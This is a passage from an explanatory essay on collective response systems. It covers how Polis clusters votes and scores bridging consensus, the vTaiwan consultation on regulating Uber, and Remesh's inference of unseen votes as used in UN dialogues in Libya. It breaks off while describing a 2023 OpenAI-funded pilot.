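# Collective response systems and bridging: making collective decisions legitimate at large scale

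## The open problem and how Polis finds agreement across groups

A collective response system is a process in which many people answer the same prompt in their own words, evaluate one another's answers, and receive a summary of what the group thinks. The best-known examples are Polis, an open-source web application that informed Taiwan's regulation of Uber, and Remesh, a commercial platform that the United Nations has used to consult people in Libya. Advocates hope that thousands or even millions of people can use such systems to make decisions together that represent them and that others have reason to accept. *Bridging Systems*, by Ovadya and Thorburn (2023), researchers at Harvard and King's College London, includes this goal in a wider research agenda on how systems that direct people's attention could reward understanding across divides.

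Ordinary discussion breaks down at large numbers because people have to take turns. If each person speaks for three minutes while the others listen, a thousand people need fifty hours, and a million need 50,000 hours, or twenty-five years of full-time work. If they all talk at once, the result is noise, as Ovadya points out in *'Generative CI' through Collective Response Systems* (2023) ("CI" stands for collective intelligence). In practice a few people speak, and those closest to a problem often reach the fewest people. Ballots and opinion polls work for any number of people, but whoever drafts the question also fixes the possible answers.

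One remedy is to hold the discussion in a smaller group. A mini-public is a small, diverse group that learns about a policy issue and discusses it with impartial facilitators. Organisers choose its members by sortition, a lottery that they usually balance so that the group matches the population. Ireland has used mini-publics on abortion law and France on climate policy. Members get time and help to consider the issue, but everybody else is left out of the discussion.

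Mini-publics and online consultations can both be judged by three tests. Representativeness is how closely the participants and the views the process reports match the affected population. Legitimacy is whether those affected, including those who lose, have good reason to accept the process and its result. Scale is whether the process still works with thousands or millions of participants instead of dozens. A mini-public can be representative but hard to scale. An open website can draw ten thousand volunteers, but they may differ from the population in age, schooling and interest in the subject.

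### Bridging and its open questions

Ovadya and Thorburn use "bridging" to mean increasing mutual understanding and trust across divides. People need not end up agreeing, and Ovadya and Thorburn say explicitly that they want to preserve productive conflict. Their argument starts from the fact that nobody can read everything. Editors, facilitators and recommendation algorithms therefore choose what most people see, and their choices reward some kinds of behaviour over others. A social media feed that ranks posts by clicks and comments rewards provocation. Bridging-based ranking instead orders items by their support among people who usually disagree. Community Notes, the system on X (formerly Twitter) that lets users add context to misleading posts, works roughly this way. It shows a note only if raters with differing viewpoints find it helpful.

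However, support across a divide is only a proxy for bridging. People on every side like puppy videos, for example, but these videos don't change political discourse. Ovadya and Thorburn also mention a study in which an intervention both reduced hostility between partisans and increased support for partisan violence, so even direct measures of better relations can conflict.

*Bridging Systems* has "governance" in its subtitle and contains six sets of open questions, on eliciting data, modelling relationships, signals, metrics, evaluation, and risks. None has the heading "governance", so a reader has to piece together the governance problem from several places.

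Part of the open problem is how to model divisions. Ovadya and Thorburn ask whether to represent a population as separate clusters, as Polis does, or as a continuum, as Community Notes does (question 2.1), and how best to implement the chosen representation (2.2). They also ask how to tell a deep political divide from a harmless difference, such as that between librarians and people who like fishing (2.3). If the organisers of a consultation mistake a harmless difference for a deep divide, they will look for agreement between groups whose differences don't matter to anyone.

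They then ask what "bridging-bait" would look like (3.6) and which signals best resist strategic manipulation (5.3). These questions matter more when the output feeds into law, because interest groups then have a reason to coordinate their votes. They also ask where bridging is appropriate and where it would be worse than the status quo (6.2). For instance, if left and right share a prejudice against a minority, a statement expressing it would bridge them. Some critics also argue that destructive conflict can drive needed social change.

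Ovadya and Thorburn address who should settle these matters in their discussion of risks, not in their numbered questions. They write that a ranking rule makes some kinds of communication easier and others harder, and they consider it unresolved how anyone can make such decisions in a way that respects democracy and subsidiarity (the principle that decisions belong at the most local level able to make them).

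### Responding, evaluating and distilling

Ovadya divides a collective response process into three steps, and illustrates them with an example in which organisers ask five thousand residents of a city to name its most important challenge in education. In the responding step, each resident may write a short answer, typically one to three sentences. In the evaluating step, each resident votes on some of the other answers. In the distilling step, software combines the votes and identifies the answers with the most approval, or the most common ground across divides. Everyone writes and votes in parallel, so the process takes little longer for five thousand people than for fifty. Ovadya says it can take as little as five minutes.

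Each resident votes on only a fraction of the answers, so the system has to estimate what the whole group thinks. It also needs a rule for which answers count as "best", which Ovadya deliberately leaves open.

Ovadya says that a single round, though fast, will on its own elicit only "gut opinions, not considered judgments". Citizens' assemblies (a kind of mini-public) and deliberative polls, which survey a random sample before and after discussion, go deeper by giving people educational materials, access to experts, paid time and neutral moderation. He thinks important decisions require this. Repeated rounds, which he calls a collective dialogue, recover some of the depth. The residents might name their biggest challenge in one round and propose solutions to it in the next. Where possible, he would use collective response processes alongside deeper deliberation, for example to gather public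 input for a citizens' assembly.

### How Polis turns votes into a ranking

A Polis conversation starts with a prompt and, usually, a few statements from the organiser. Participants see one statement at a time and choose agree, disagree or pass. They can add their own statements but cannot reply to anyone else's. The developers left out discussion threads to stop individuals from dragging a conversation off topic. *Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021) describes the calculation that follows.

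The software records the votes in a matrix with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. An agreement is +1, a disagreement −1 and a pass 0. Most cells are usually empty. Polis fills each gap with the average of the votes the statement received, so a statement with 30 agreements and 10 disagreements gets +0.5 in every empty cell. It removes participants with fewer than seven votes, a threshold its developers call somewhat arbitrary.

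Polis then flattens the matrix into a two-dimensional map using principal components analysis, a standard technique that finds the direction along which participants' votes vary most, then a second direction at right angles to it. People who voted alike land close together. The filled-in averages pull people with few votes towards the centre, so Polis multiplies each person's distance from the centre by √(C/Cₚ), where C is the number of statements and Cₚ is the number that person voted on. Someone who voted on 25 of 100 statements moves twice as far from the centre. Flattening also discards much of the variation in the votes. In the Uber consultation, the two directions captured about 28% of it.

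Polis forms opinion groups from participants' positions on the map, without using demographic questions. A clustering algorithm called k-means assigns each participant to the nearest of several centres, moves each centre to the middle of its members, and repeats. Polis tries two, three, four and five groups and keeps the number with the best silhouette coefficient, which measures how much closer people sit to their own group than to other groups.

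While people are still voting, Polis also has to choose which statement each of them sees next. It draws at random, with a weight for every statement:

Priority = [agreement rate × (1 − pass rate) × (1 + E) × (1 + 2^(3 − N/5))]²

Here E measures how far a vote on the statement would move someone from the centre of the map, and N is the number of votes so far. The last factor is 9 for a statement with no votes, 2 after fifteen, and close to 1 after forty, which gives new statements a chance to be shown.

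Finally, Polis scores each statement c for group-aware consensus:

C(c) = product over all groups of (1 + agrees in the group) / (2 + votes in the group)

Each fraction estimates the probability that a member of the group agrees. The added 1 and 2 set the estimate to one half when nobody in the group has voted, and they prevent division by zero. A pass counts as a vote, so it lowers the estimate just as a disagreement does.

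Take a conversation with 800 people in group A and 200 in group B, all of whom have voted on two statements.

| Statement | Agrees in A (of 800) | Agrees in B (of 200) | Overall agreement | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X | 760 | 20 | 78% | 0.10 |
| Y | 480 | 130 | 61% | 0.39 |

For X the calculation is 761/802 × 21/202, or 0.949 × 0.104. For Y it is 481/802 × 131/202, or 0.600 × 0.649. Y ranks first by a wide margin, even though X has 170 more supporters. The developers designed the score to counter a tyranny of the majority, and in this example the top statement has majority support in both groups. X may still appear in the results because Polis also lists the statements that best distinguish each group, and members of A are about nine times as likely as members of B to agree with X.

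A ranking always has a top item, even when there is little agreement. The Computational Democracy Project, the nonprofit behind Polis, concedes in its *FAQ* that nothing prevents a thousand participants from splitting evenly on every statement, but says this never seems to happen. That observation covers only the conversations people have chosen to run, so anyone reading a Polis report should look at the agreement rates within each group as well as the ranking.

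### Small groups, many groups and unstable groups

The formula has no term for group size, so Group B would have the same influence with 20 members as with 200. The Computational Democracy Project presents this as intentional in *Group Informed Consensus*, explaining that even one small group united in opposition can keep a statement from scoring highly, however unanimous the others are. This gives members of B a reason to accept the result as legitimate, but the 780 people who support X may ask why 180 disagreements and passes in one group outweighed them.

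The protection weakens as the number of groups grows. With five groups, a statement with 95% agreement in four of them and 10% in the fifth scores about 0.081. A statement with 60% agreement in every group scores about 0.078, so it ranks lower even though a majority of each group supports it. The same level of agreement also produces a lower score when there are more groups. Agreement of 70% in every group gives 0.49 with two groups and 0.17 with five. A score therefore means little without the number of groups, and comparing scores between conversations is unsafe.

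*The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) shows that the product can rank a statement with majority support in only one group above a statement with majority support in both. Suppose one group has 70 voters, another has 30, and two statements each have 60 supporters. If 60% of each group supports the first statement, its score (leaving out the added 1 and 2) is 0.36. If all 30 voters in the small group but only 30 of the 70 in the large one support the second, its score is 0.43, so Polis would rank it higher. Remesh uses the lowest group's agreement rate, which would rank the first statement higher.

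All this assumes that the groups are real. The Computational Democracy Project says in *Opinion Groups* that there is no single right way to detect them, and that it keeps k-means, an old and limited method, partly because its results are predictable and easy to interpret. It also says the consensus score can vary significantly with the groups chosen. Blair and colleagues found that the score can go badly wrong when they applied the Polis method to ballots from the 2007 French presidential election, on which 2,836 voters had approved as many of the 12 candidates as they liked. The centrist François Bayrou had the approval of 47% of these voters, spread widely across the political spectrum, but Polis's score ranked him 11th.

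Both proposed alternatives ranked him first. Pairwise disagreement scores an item by adding up how often each pair of its supporters differs on the other items. To score an item, p-mean bridging splits voters into supporters and opponents of each item in turn, measures support for the scored item on both sides, and averages over all the splits. In the main experiments, it used the lower of the two approval rates in each split. Neither method depends on a single division of voters into groups. In a Polis conversation about Seattle's $15 minimum wage, the three methods each ranked a different statement first. Polis's top statement was a worry about higher prices, with 59% approval. The top statement under pairwise disagreement called the policy a good if imperfect start on income inequality and had 72% approval.

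Missing votes make the grouping even less reliable. When Blair and colleagues hid more than half of the French votes at random, the Polis ranking differed noticeably from the one based on complete data. When they simulated how Polis chooses what to display, the two rankings became negatively correlated at low observation rates, while the alternatives stayed stable. The median Polis dataset in the public archive they used contains only 15.5% of the possible votes. However, the test may exaggerate the problem because it had only 12 candidates. At 15%, each person has about two votes, so a filter that removes anyone with fewer than seven leaves almost nobody to cluster. In a real conversation with 200 statements, the same rate would give about thirty votes per person.

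### Who shapes the data

Moderators can remove statements, and under a stricter setting they approve each one before anyone else sees it. Small and colleagues admit that this can introduce bias and that Polis relies on "benevolent moderators". They also note that early participants miss later statements unless they return, and that early statements collect more votes. They call their treatment of missing votes "somewhat ad hoc", and it rests on assumptions that the display rule violates, because people do not vote on a random sample of statements. Blair and colleagues found that the published description bases E on an imaginary participant who agrees with the statement, while the source code uses one who disagrees.

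The display rule matters especially for minorities because the weight it gives a statement rises with the square of overall agreement. In the example above, a statement that only group B supports can reach at most 20% agreement. Other things equal, it gets about a fifteenth of the weight of statement X, so people in group A who might support it are less likely to see it.

The score also does not correct for who takes part. Small and colleagues report that the full opinion map engages some audiences, typically younger, better educated and more at ease with technology, and puts others off. If taxi drivers do not join a consultation on taxis, no clustering method will recover their views. The organisers of the Uber consultation told participants on its page, *UberX 自用車載客* ("UberX private-car passenger service"), that the purpose was to find diverse groups and shared opinions, not to count heads.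 That is the right way to read a Polis result, and it limits what an official can claim from one.

### What a proportional rule would pick

Polis scores every statement separately. Another approach is to judge a list of selected statements as a whole, by whom it represents. *Representation with Incomplete Votes* (Halpern, Kehne and colleagues, 2022) observes that choosing a few statements based on agree and disagree votes is mathematically equivalent to electing a committee. If 51% of participants support one set of statements and 49% support another, a list of the most popular statements will contain only those from the first set. A requirement called justified representation rules this out. With n participants and k places on the list, a group of n/k people is large enough to deserve a place. If everyone in such a group agrees with some statement, at least one of them must agree with a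 statement on the list.

The requirement can also protect members of a majority whom a bridging score would leave unrepresented. In the example of groups A and B, if Polis fills a list of five with statements like Y, all supported by the same people, then 320 members of A agree with nothing on the list. At least 280 of them agree with X, which is more than the threshold of 1,000/5, or 200, so the list fails the requirement. Replacing one of the five statements with X fixes this, even though X has a bridging score of only 0.10.

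Proportional approval voting, a well-known rule that meets the requirement, scores a list by giving it one point for the first statement a participant agrees with, half a point for the second, a third of a point for the third, and so on, then adding up the points across participants. Finding the best list is computationally hard and needs more votes than participants cast; in the Uber consultation, they voted on roughly 5% of the statements. Halpern and colleagues therefore designed a method that uses earlier votes to decide which statements to show people. They tested it in simulations on 13 Polis datasets, first removing statements that more than 60% of participants approved. Near-universal agreement makes representation trivial, so the choice of rule matters most for the statements that remain. The method met their benchmark for fair representation in 83% of cases, while choosing the most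 popular statements met it in 62%, even with access to every vote.

*Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (Hafid, Berriche and Cointet, 2026) compared proportional, bridging and popularity rules on American discussions of the right to protest. When only two or three statements could be chosen on a controversial question, proportional rules generally left the fewest people without a statement they agreed with. Bridging did better than popularity on this measure but usually worse than the proportional rules, and it found the statements with the broadest support across political groups. No rule was best on every criterion. The paper's bridging rule scored each statement by its lowest approval rate among groups defined by participants' declared politics, so the result does not transfer directly to Polis, which multiplies approval rates across clusters.

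Officials have reason to prefer a bridging score if they want to know where the camps overlap, or a proportional list if they want to know what each camp thinks. Somebody has to choose between them before the votes come in, and Hafid and colleagues note that platforms typically do not make this choice transparent to participants. *Computing Consensus* (2026), a critical study of the Computational Democracy Project, argues that technologists who offer to save democracy with software are also producing a particular idea of what democracy is.

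## vTaiwan and the regulation of Uber

Polis had its first large test in national policymaking in Taiwan in 2015, and advocates still cite the Uber consultation there more than any other. The consultation had its origins in the Sunflower Movement of 2014, when students and activists occupied government buildings for more than three weeks and stopped a trade agreement that they feared would give China too much influence over Taiwan's economy. g0v (pronounced "gov zero"), a community of volunteer programmers and activists, played a leading part in the movement, according to MIT Technology Review's *The simple but ingenious system Taiwan uses to crowdsource its laws* (2018). Moats and Tseng recount in *Sorting a Public?* that Jaclyn Tsai, a cabinet minister, later presented a prototype consultation platform at a g0v hackathon. Volunteers developed it into vTaiwan. Audrey Tang, a programmer who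 had helped to run the protesters' communications, advised the cabinet and became digital minister in October 2016.

vTaiwan divides its process into four stages: proposal, opinion, reflection and legislation. First somebody proposes an issue, and the government has to agree to take part. Volunteers then rewrite the background material in plain language, and the public votes on statements in Polis. Next comes a live-streamed meeting of officials, companies and experts. Finally the ministry drafts a rule or a bill. The community's own slides show a similar path from question to law, with a note in Chinese meaning roughly "ideally".

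vTaiwan's first cases did without the mass vote. They depended on every domestic stakeholder joining a working group, so that nobody in the media or parliament could dismiss the result. Tang said that this process did not work for Uber.

### The 2015 consultation

Uber at first charged more than taxis, and taxi drivers tolerated it. Then it introduced UberX, which charged less than taxis and used private cars and drivers without professional licences. Tang recalled that taxi drivers surrounded the transport ministry and demanded that it declare the service illegal. The consultation was about whether UberX should have to follow the same laws as taxis and rental-car companies.

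The organisers invited taxi drivers and Uber drivers, posted on social media, and bought Facebook advertisements to reach people of different regions and genders. They stopped recruiting once they judged the numbers comparable to an opinion poll. Small and colleagues report that close to 2,000 people took part, and that about 100 of them, roughly one in twenty, wrote the nearly 200 statements put to the vote. After moderation and the removal of people with fewer than seven votes, 1,238 participants and 98 statements remained for analysis. That is a respectable size for a poll, but the participants were volunteers rather than a random sample.

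Polis found four opinion groups on the first day of official voting, three on the second and two by the third. One of the final two groups opposed Uber and worried about safety, lax regulation and unfair competition. The other preferred Uber's service and thought it was sufficiently regulated. Both groups supported liability insurance, fair regulation and better taxis. One popular statement asked the government to face the challenge from Uber while improving the supervision of taxis, so that passengers and taxi drivers could enjoy the same quality of service. Agreement also depended on wording. The anti-Uber group rejected the statement that taxi drivers "have bad manners" but accepted that taxi service could improve.

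MIT Technology Review reported that this agreement emerged because participants began to write statements that would win votes from the other side. However, the record that Moats and Tseng obtained shows that a moderator entered the first ten statements about two weeks before official voting opened. These included insurance for Uber drivers, local taxes, and the freedom for drivers to work for several companies. The magazine's account of the consensus includes both insurance and the freedom to work for several companies. Participants did vote for these ideas and wrote further statements about insurance themselves, but the organisers had introduced both subjects.

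Moats and Tseng also doubt that there were two distinct camps. The prompt was worded for a yes or no answer, and many statements drew support from both groups. The moderator deleted or rephrased some statements that were long or unclear, including several that attacked the government for failing to shut Uber down. However, Moats and Tseng's maps of the debate use only agree votes, so they may miss hostility that people expressed by voting disagree.

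### The August meeting

On 27 August 2015 about thirty people introduced themselves at a meeting in the cabinet's offices, and almost 200 watched online. The transcript is on archive.tw, a public archive of Tang's meetings and interviews. The host presented six joint recommendations from Polis and said some contradicted one another. The ministry, Uber and the fleet company Taiwan Taxi then each made their case.

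The ministry's representative, Wang Mu-heng, said that Uber was running a transport business because it set the fares, trained the drivers and dispatched the cars. Taiwan's cities already had more taxis than they needed, and drivers earned little. Uber replied that it only matched passengers with people who had spare cars. It complained that a rental-car company needed NT$5 million in capital and ten new vehicles, which made no sense for somebody driving a few hours a week. Taiwan Taxi said it had offered an app since 2011 but had to charge the metered fare, while Uber could raise prices at busy times. Wang Ming-hsiung, who chaired the Taipei taxi association, said he was sick of Uber but had told his members that nobody could stop it. He offered to supply Uber with licensed cars.

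Uber's presenters also showed a selection of Polis results and said that 80–90% of participants wanted new regulations. Uber took this to mean a new legal category for private cars, but the ministry thought that other countries' new rules resembled those Taiwan already had for taxis. Both could endorse "fair regulation", so the shared statement left the main dispute unresolved.

Face-to-face questioning produced information and a promise that votes could not. One participant asked which insurer stood behind the NT$20 million of cover that Uber advertised. Uber's representatives could not name one, but their side eventually promised to send the policy to the minister's office. Uber's lawyer agreed that professional licences and police checks were a smaller obstacle than the rules on vehicles. Tsai closed by asking Uber to disclose its income in Taiwan and to say whether its local company would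 answer for disputes with passengers. The participants did not agree on a text, and the host described the process as still at "stage zero", collecting opinions.

### From UberX to taxis

In a July 2016 interview, also on archive.tw (2016), Tang said that cars booked through an app would not need to be yellow, but only yellow taxis could pick people up on the street. This became part of a new category, the multi-purpose taxi. Tang also said that the new administration had devised three tactics to move UberX drivers to legal alternatives, one of which was to cancel approval of Uber's foreign investment. According to archive.tw, these tactics were separate from the vTaiwan consensus.

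Uber kept UberX running. The government then raised the maximum fine for unlicensed passenger transport to NT$25 million, and Uber suspended its service in February 2017. It returned that April under a compromise in which licensed rental-car companies provided the cars and drivers and Uber handled bookings through its app. Uber had already mentioned working with rental companies at the 2015 meeting.

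Taxi companies objected that these cars were effectively taxis but didn't have to follow the taxi rules. In 2019 the ministry sided with them and required rental cars with drivers to charge by the hour or day instead of by the trip. Uber said this would destroy its business in Taiwan, and its drivers protested. The ministry replied that the drivers could become multi-purpose taxi drivers, and by the end of the year Uber was moving its service into that category. Tang says that Uber became a registered taxi fleet that never charges less than the metered fare, and that taxis no longer have to be yellow and can charge more when demand is high. Some established fleets now take bookings through Uber's app.

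Most plausibly, the consultation helped to shape what the government offered Uber, such as unpainted cars and flexible fares, and enforcement made Uber accept it. The outcome fits what both opinion groups supported, and MIT Technology Review wrote that the government adopted regulations along the lines vTaiwan had produced. But Wang Mu-heng told the August meeting that the government was already working on higher-grade taxis, and Germany and Spain also pushed Uber towards licensed vehicles without a Polis consultation. Tang has said that Uber became a taxi company in response to social norms and not because the government forced it, which is hard to reconcile with the fines and the 2019 rule.

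### The count of cases

Articles about vTaiwan often repeat that it has handled 26 cases, 80% of which led to government action. MIT Technology Review took these figures in August 2018 from vTaiwan's website, which used the phrase "decisive government action". vTaiwan's *Where do we go as a society?* (2023) gives more than 28 cases and the same 80%, but does not define decisive action or list the outcome of each case.

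The claim grew as others repeated it. In January 2020 an interviewer asked Tang about "26 pieces of legislation" (archive.tw, 2020). Tang replied that the number had not changed and that a few had moved from draft to law. *The Life of a Digital Democracy*, a chapter of *Plurality* by Tang and the economist Glen Weyl, says that 80% of 28 issues led to "legislative action".

Not every vTaiwan case led to a law. In March 2016 about 450 people worked on rules for selling alcohol online. To keep children from buying it, they proposed that a few approved platforms take payment by credit card and that buyers collect their purchases at convenience stores. The government sent parliament a draft bill within weeks, but a new administration then withdrew all pending bills, and this one never became law. In a case on electric scooters, stakeholders had reached an agreement by 2020, but it had not led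 to regulation. vTaiwan did contribute to laws on closely held companies and on small-scale experiments in financial technology.

Sources also disagree about the number of participants. MIT Technology Review reported that 200,000 people had taken part in a vTaiwan discussion, and Plurality calls them users. Participedia, an online catalogue of participation projects, says 200,000 is the size of the mailing list and that not everyone on it participates. Citing a 2017 report, it says individual Polis discussions drew 350 to 2,300 people. Even if all 26 cases had reached the top of that range, the total would be below 60,000. vTaiwan has therefore shown that Polis can handle a couple of thousand people on one question, which is useful but far fewer than the millions that advocates have in mind.

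### What made ministries answer

An online account of the consultation, *How has the discussion on Uber evolved in vTaiwan?*, describes the process as binding. The government had promised to act on points of consensus or to explain, one by one, why it could not. This promise was political and had no legal force. In the 2020 interview, Tang said it held as long as a minister was willing to summon the relevant officials, and that opposition parties would attack any cabinet that backed out. A clause in the proposed Digital Communications Act would have made a response compulsory, but parliament did not pass it. Jason Hsu, an opposition legislator who had helped to create vTaiwan, called the platform "a tiger without teeth". The promise also applied only to issues that the government had agreed to discuss.

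Much of the method moved to Join, a government website for petitions and consultation. Tang describes the process as roughly the same, but run by career officials instead of g0v volunteers. If a petition passes 5,000 signatures, an agency that has agreed to take part must respond to it point by point, though it may refuse the request. Join attracts older and less technical users than vTaiwan and covers subjects such as hospitals and fishing bans. More than 10,000 people voted on a proposal to cane people convicted of drunk driving, sexual assault or child abuse. Opinion on caning split three ways, but the statements the groups agreed on were about prevention, and officials later considered alcohol locks for cars. By 2020 the site had received over ten million visitors in a country of 23 million.

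vTaiwan itself still exists, but in a different role. In 2023 it worked with the research institute Chatham House and the AI Objectives Institute, a nonprofit, on an OpenAI programme for public input into AI. An October 2025 note, *vTaiwanは2025年現在は政府支援を受けていない* (2025) ("vTaiwan does not receive government support as of 2025"), quotes a case study that describes it as run entirely by volunteers, without direct government support. It can still propose policies, but anyone who cites it as Taiwan's official way of making digital law is describing the past.

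### Random invitations in 2024

Taiwan's digital ministry recruited differently in March 2024, when it organised an online assembly on fraudulent advertisements, many of which used fake celebrity endorsements. The ministry texted 200,000 randomly chosen phone numbers, then selected about 450 willing participants so that the group resembled the population. They received background information and discussed the options in small video groups, much as in a deliberative poll. That July, parliament passed an anti-fraud law that requires large platforms to verify who is paying for advertisements.

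With random invitation, people can hear about the assembly without following g0v or seeing a Facebook post, and the organisers can correct the mix of ages, regions and genders. vTaiwan's organisers had no such control over who took part. When the 2020 interviewer asked about the demographics of participation, Tang talked about outreach through media partners and gave no breakdown. However, most people ignore random invitations, and those who answer may be unusually interested or trusting.

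A lottery would also have suited the Uber question less well. Wang Mu-heng counted 86,000 taxi drivers in 2015, so a random group of 450 people would probably have included only about two, who would have had little chance of representing a trade whose livelihood was at stake. Targeted invitations are better for finding out what a rule would do to the people it affects, while a lottery is better for showing what the public would accept, so Taiwan could have used both for Uber.

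### Connor's "illusions of consensus"

Janet Connor, an anthropologist at Leiden University, questions whether Polis finds consensus. In *Computing Consensus*, she argues that Polis's developers treat consensus as a pattern that already exists in people's opinions and that software only has to reveal. She contrasts this with an older view, associated with the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, that people create consensus by reasoning with one another. Polis removes a statement's speaker and setting and counts clicks. Connor says that this treats political conflict as noise and produces "illusions of consensus". Rogier de la Rive Box, who leads a Dutch civic association, told her that his group gave up Polis after one trial because the statements it labelled as consensus had no substantive connection to one another.

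Her main example is an experiment in which the developers asked Claude, Anthropic's language model, to write statements likely to win agreement in Bowling Green, Kentucky. Claude produced generalities about a safe and thriving community, whereas the statements residents had written and supported were about internet prices, traffic, and property developers with too much influence over the city. This is good evidence against letting a language model write the consensus, but weaker evidence against Polis, because the residents' specific complaints came out of an ordinary Polis vote.

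Defenders of vTaiwan can also reply that it never treated the vote as the end of the discussion. Shareable's *Open-data Hactivists Help Taipei Craft Regulatory Response to Uber* reported that the results of the Uber poll helped set the agenda for the August meeting. De la Rive Box also wanted people to discuss the statements in person. The transcript partly supports this defense. The host admitted that the recommendations conflicted, the taxi trade and Uber argued openly about money and law, and nobody dismissed their dispute as irrelevant.

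But the thirty or so people at the meeting were mostly officials, company representatives and academics, and none introduced themselves as an Uber driver. The 1,238 people whose votes Polis analysed had agreed on a list of concerns that any rule should address, but they had not reasoned their way to a shared position, and Uber could present their votes as support for its own. Connor's criticism therefore applies to the larger claim, made by MIT Technology Review in 2018, that consensus had replaced the divide between the two camps; a year later the taxi trade and Uber were fighting over rental cars.

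## Remesh and the use of AI to estimate and summarise opinion

In Taiwan's Uber consultation, people voted online and officials questioned the companies at a separate meeting. Remesh combines voting and follow-up questions in one session of about an hour. Remesh's *The world’s first collective dialogue system* lists mostly commercial uses, such as testing advertisements and packaging.

A live session starts when a moderator sends everyone an open question. Each participant writes a short answer and then evaluates a few answers by other people, which the software picks at random. In half of these tasks the participant agrees or disagrees with an answer, and in the other half chooses between two answers. A model then estimates how participants would have voted on the answers they did not evaluate. Within minutes the moderator sees the answers ranked by the estimated percentage of people who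 agree, overall and in each demographic group. If many people in a session on the cost of living complain about rents, for instance, the moderator can ask about rents next. Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023) say in *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* that a typical session has about thirty such rounds. Andrew Konya works at Remesh, and much of the published evidence on the platform comes from its makers.

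Unlike Polis, Remesh groups people by their self-declared age, religion or party, and it controls how much each person votes. Polis participants can stop whenever they like, and *Diverse Committees with Incomplete or Inaccurate Approval Ballots* (2025) reports that often up to a third of them respond to only one statement, while a few vote on hundreds.

### Why most of the votes are estimates

Suppose 1,000 people each write one answer and vote on 15 others. Together they cast 15,000 of about a million possible votes, or 1.5%. Each answer gets about 15 votes. If half of those are agreements, the margin of error is about 25 percentage points either way (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 15) ≈ 0.25). A subgroup of 100 people supplies only one or two votes per answer, far too few to tell what the subgroup thinks.

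Ranking the answers makes this worse, because answers overrated by chance move towards the top. If all 1,000 answers had exactly 50% support, about 18 of them would still get at least 12 agreements out of 15 by chance, and would appear to have 80% support or more. Recruiting more people doesn't help, because each new participant adds an answer as well as 15 votes, so each answer still gets about 15 votes.

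### How elicitation inference fills the gaps

Elicitation inference estimates how people would have voted on statements they never saw. If most people who agree with one statement also agree with another, a person's vote on the first is evidence of how they would vote on the second. Film recommendations rely on the same kind of pattern.

Bilich, Masood and colleagues (2023), in *Faster Peace via Inclusivity*, describe a version that they first presented in 2019. It assigns a number mᵢⱼ to every participant i and answer j, which represents how much i favours j. The probabilities of the two kinds of vote are then:

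P(i agrees with j) = σ(mᵢⱼ + bᵢ)

P(i prefers j to k) = σ(mᵢⱼ − mᵢₖ)

Here bᵢ is the participant's general tendency to agree, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The software fits m and b to the votes people did cast. Many tables would fit those votes equally well, so it also limits the table's nuclear norm, a quantity that stays small when a few underlying patterns explain most of the entries. The method therefore assumes that opinions on the topic follow a few patterns.

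*Elicitation Inference Optimization for Multi-Principal-Agent Alignment* (Konya, Qiu and colleagues, 2022) added a language model so that the system can also learn from the wording of an answer. They found that the number of votes needed from each person stayed constant as the numbers of people and answers grew. If that holds in practice, it removes one of the main obstacles to using these systems with very large groups.

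The accuracy figures come from a much smaller test. Bilich and colleagues recruited about 110 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid tasks, and asked them questions such as what they liked to do in their free time. The model learned from some votes and predicted others. Its accuracy levelled off at about 70–80% once it had around 15 votes and choices per person. The estimated share of the group that agreed with an answer had a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. Group totals can be more reliable than individual predictions because some individual errors cancel out.

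However, the 1.5 points is the model's estimate of its own uncertainty, and Bilich and colleagues had no complete set of votes to check it against. They also had only about 136 answers per question, so participants' votes covered roughly a tenth of the table instead of 1.5%. *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (2024) still lists calculating a margin of error for totals that include inferred votes as a problem to solve.

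### Errors that fall on minorities

An accurate model can still misrepresent a small group. Suppose 80% of a 900-person majority and 20% of a 100-person minority agree with an answer, so that overall agreement is 74%. A model with no information about the minority might give everyone a 74% chance of agreeing. Its overall estimate would be right, and predicting that every person agrees would be correct 74% of the time, which is within the range that Bilich and colleagues report. But it would put agreement in the minority at 74% instead of 20%. A bridging score based on agreement in the least supportive group would then make a divisive answer look like common ground.

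*Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy* (Lequeu, Hafid and colleagues, 2026) tested for distortions of this kind using four consultations, which together had almost 90,000 participants, 22 languages and a million votes, or about 11 per person. Besides the usual accuracy scores, it measured whether each model preserved every statement's approval rate, the approval within each group, and the clusters of people who voted alike. Models with similar accuracy differed substantially on these measures. In one illustration, a model predicted 75% of the test votes correctly, but the estimated approval of a widely supported statement fell from 80% to 40%. Anyone who uses inferred votes to identify consensus should therefore ask for the error within each group, and should not read "percent agree" on a Remesh screen as a poll result.

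### The Libyan dialogues

The UN's mission in Libya, UNSMIL, held its first digital dialogue on 16 October 2020. About 1,000 Libyans aged 18 to 30, from every region of the country and from abroad, took part for two hours. The mission wanted young people's views before a series of youth meetings that began two days later. The vast majority agreed that the conflict had no military solution. Participants most often answered "war" when the moderator asked what would happen if current efforts failed.

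A week later, on 23 October, the two sides signed a ceasefire. Enterprise, a news outlet, reported that the UN presented the responses at the negotiations as public opinion. That may have given the mediators more influence, but a commission of five military leaders from each side was already negotiating, and the timing alone doesn't show that the dialogue affected the agreement.

Stephanie Williams, the mission's acting head, held another dialogue with 1,000 Libyans in January 2021. According to UNSMIL's *ASRSG Williams conducts digital dialogue with 1000 Libyans* (2021), 76% favoured elections on 24 December that year, the date UN-led political talks had already set. Williams promised to use the answers in all the UN's negotiations, and Arab News' *Libyan election hopefuls told they hold nation’s future in their hands* reported that she cited them in public. The elections did not take place,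 and years later the mission was still asking the public about a viable path to them, according to UNSMIL's *SRSG Tetteh*.

Konya, Turan and colleagues say that the dialogues included both sides of the conflict and key minority groups, and that nobody was paid to take part. But in its announcements, UNSMIL does not explain how it recruited the participants or compare them with the population. The 76% is therefore a finding about those 1,000 people, and a mediator would need a representative sample before attributing it to Libyans in general.

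### A policy pilot for OpenAI

Recruitment was more systematic in a 2023 pilot funded by OpenAI. Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023), in *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, wrote guidelines for how AI assistants should handle medical advice, vaccine information, and wars and conflicts. They ran the process once per topic, each time with 1,500 to 1,600 Americans. The recruitment website Prolific balanced the participants to match the census, and participants earned $12–15 an hour.

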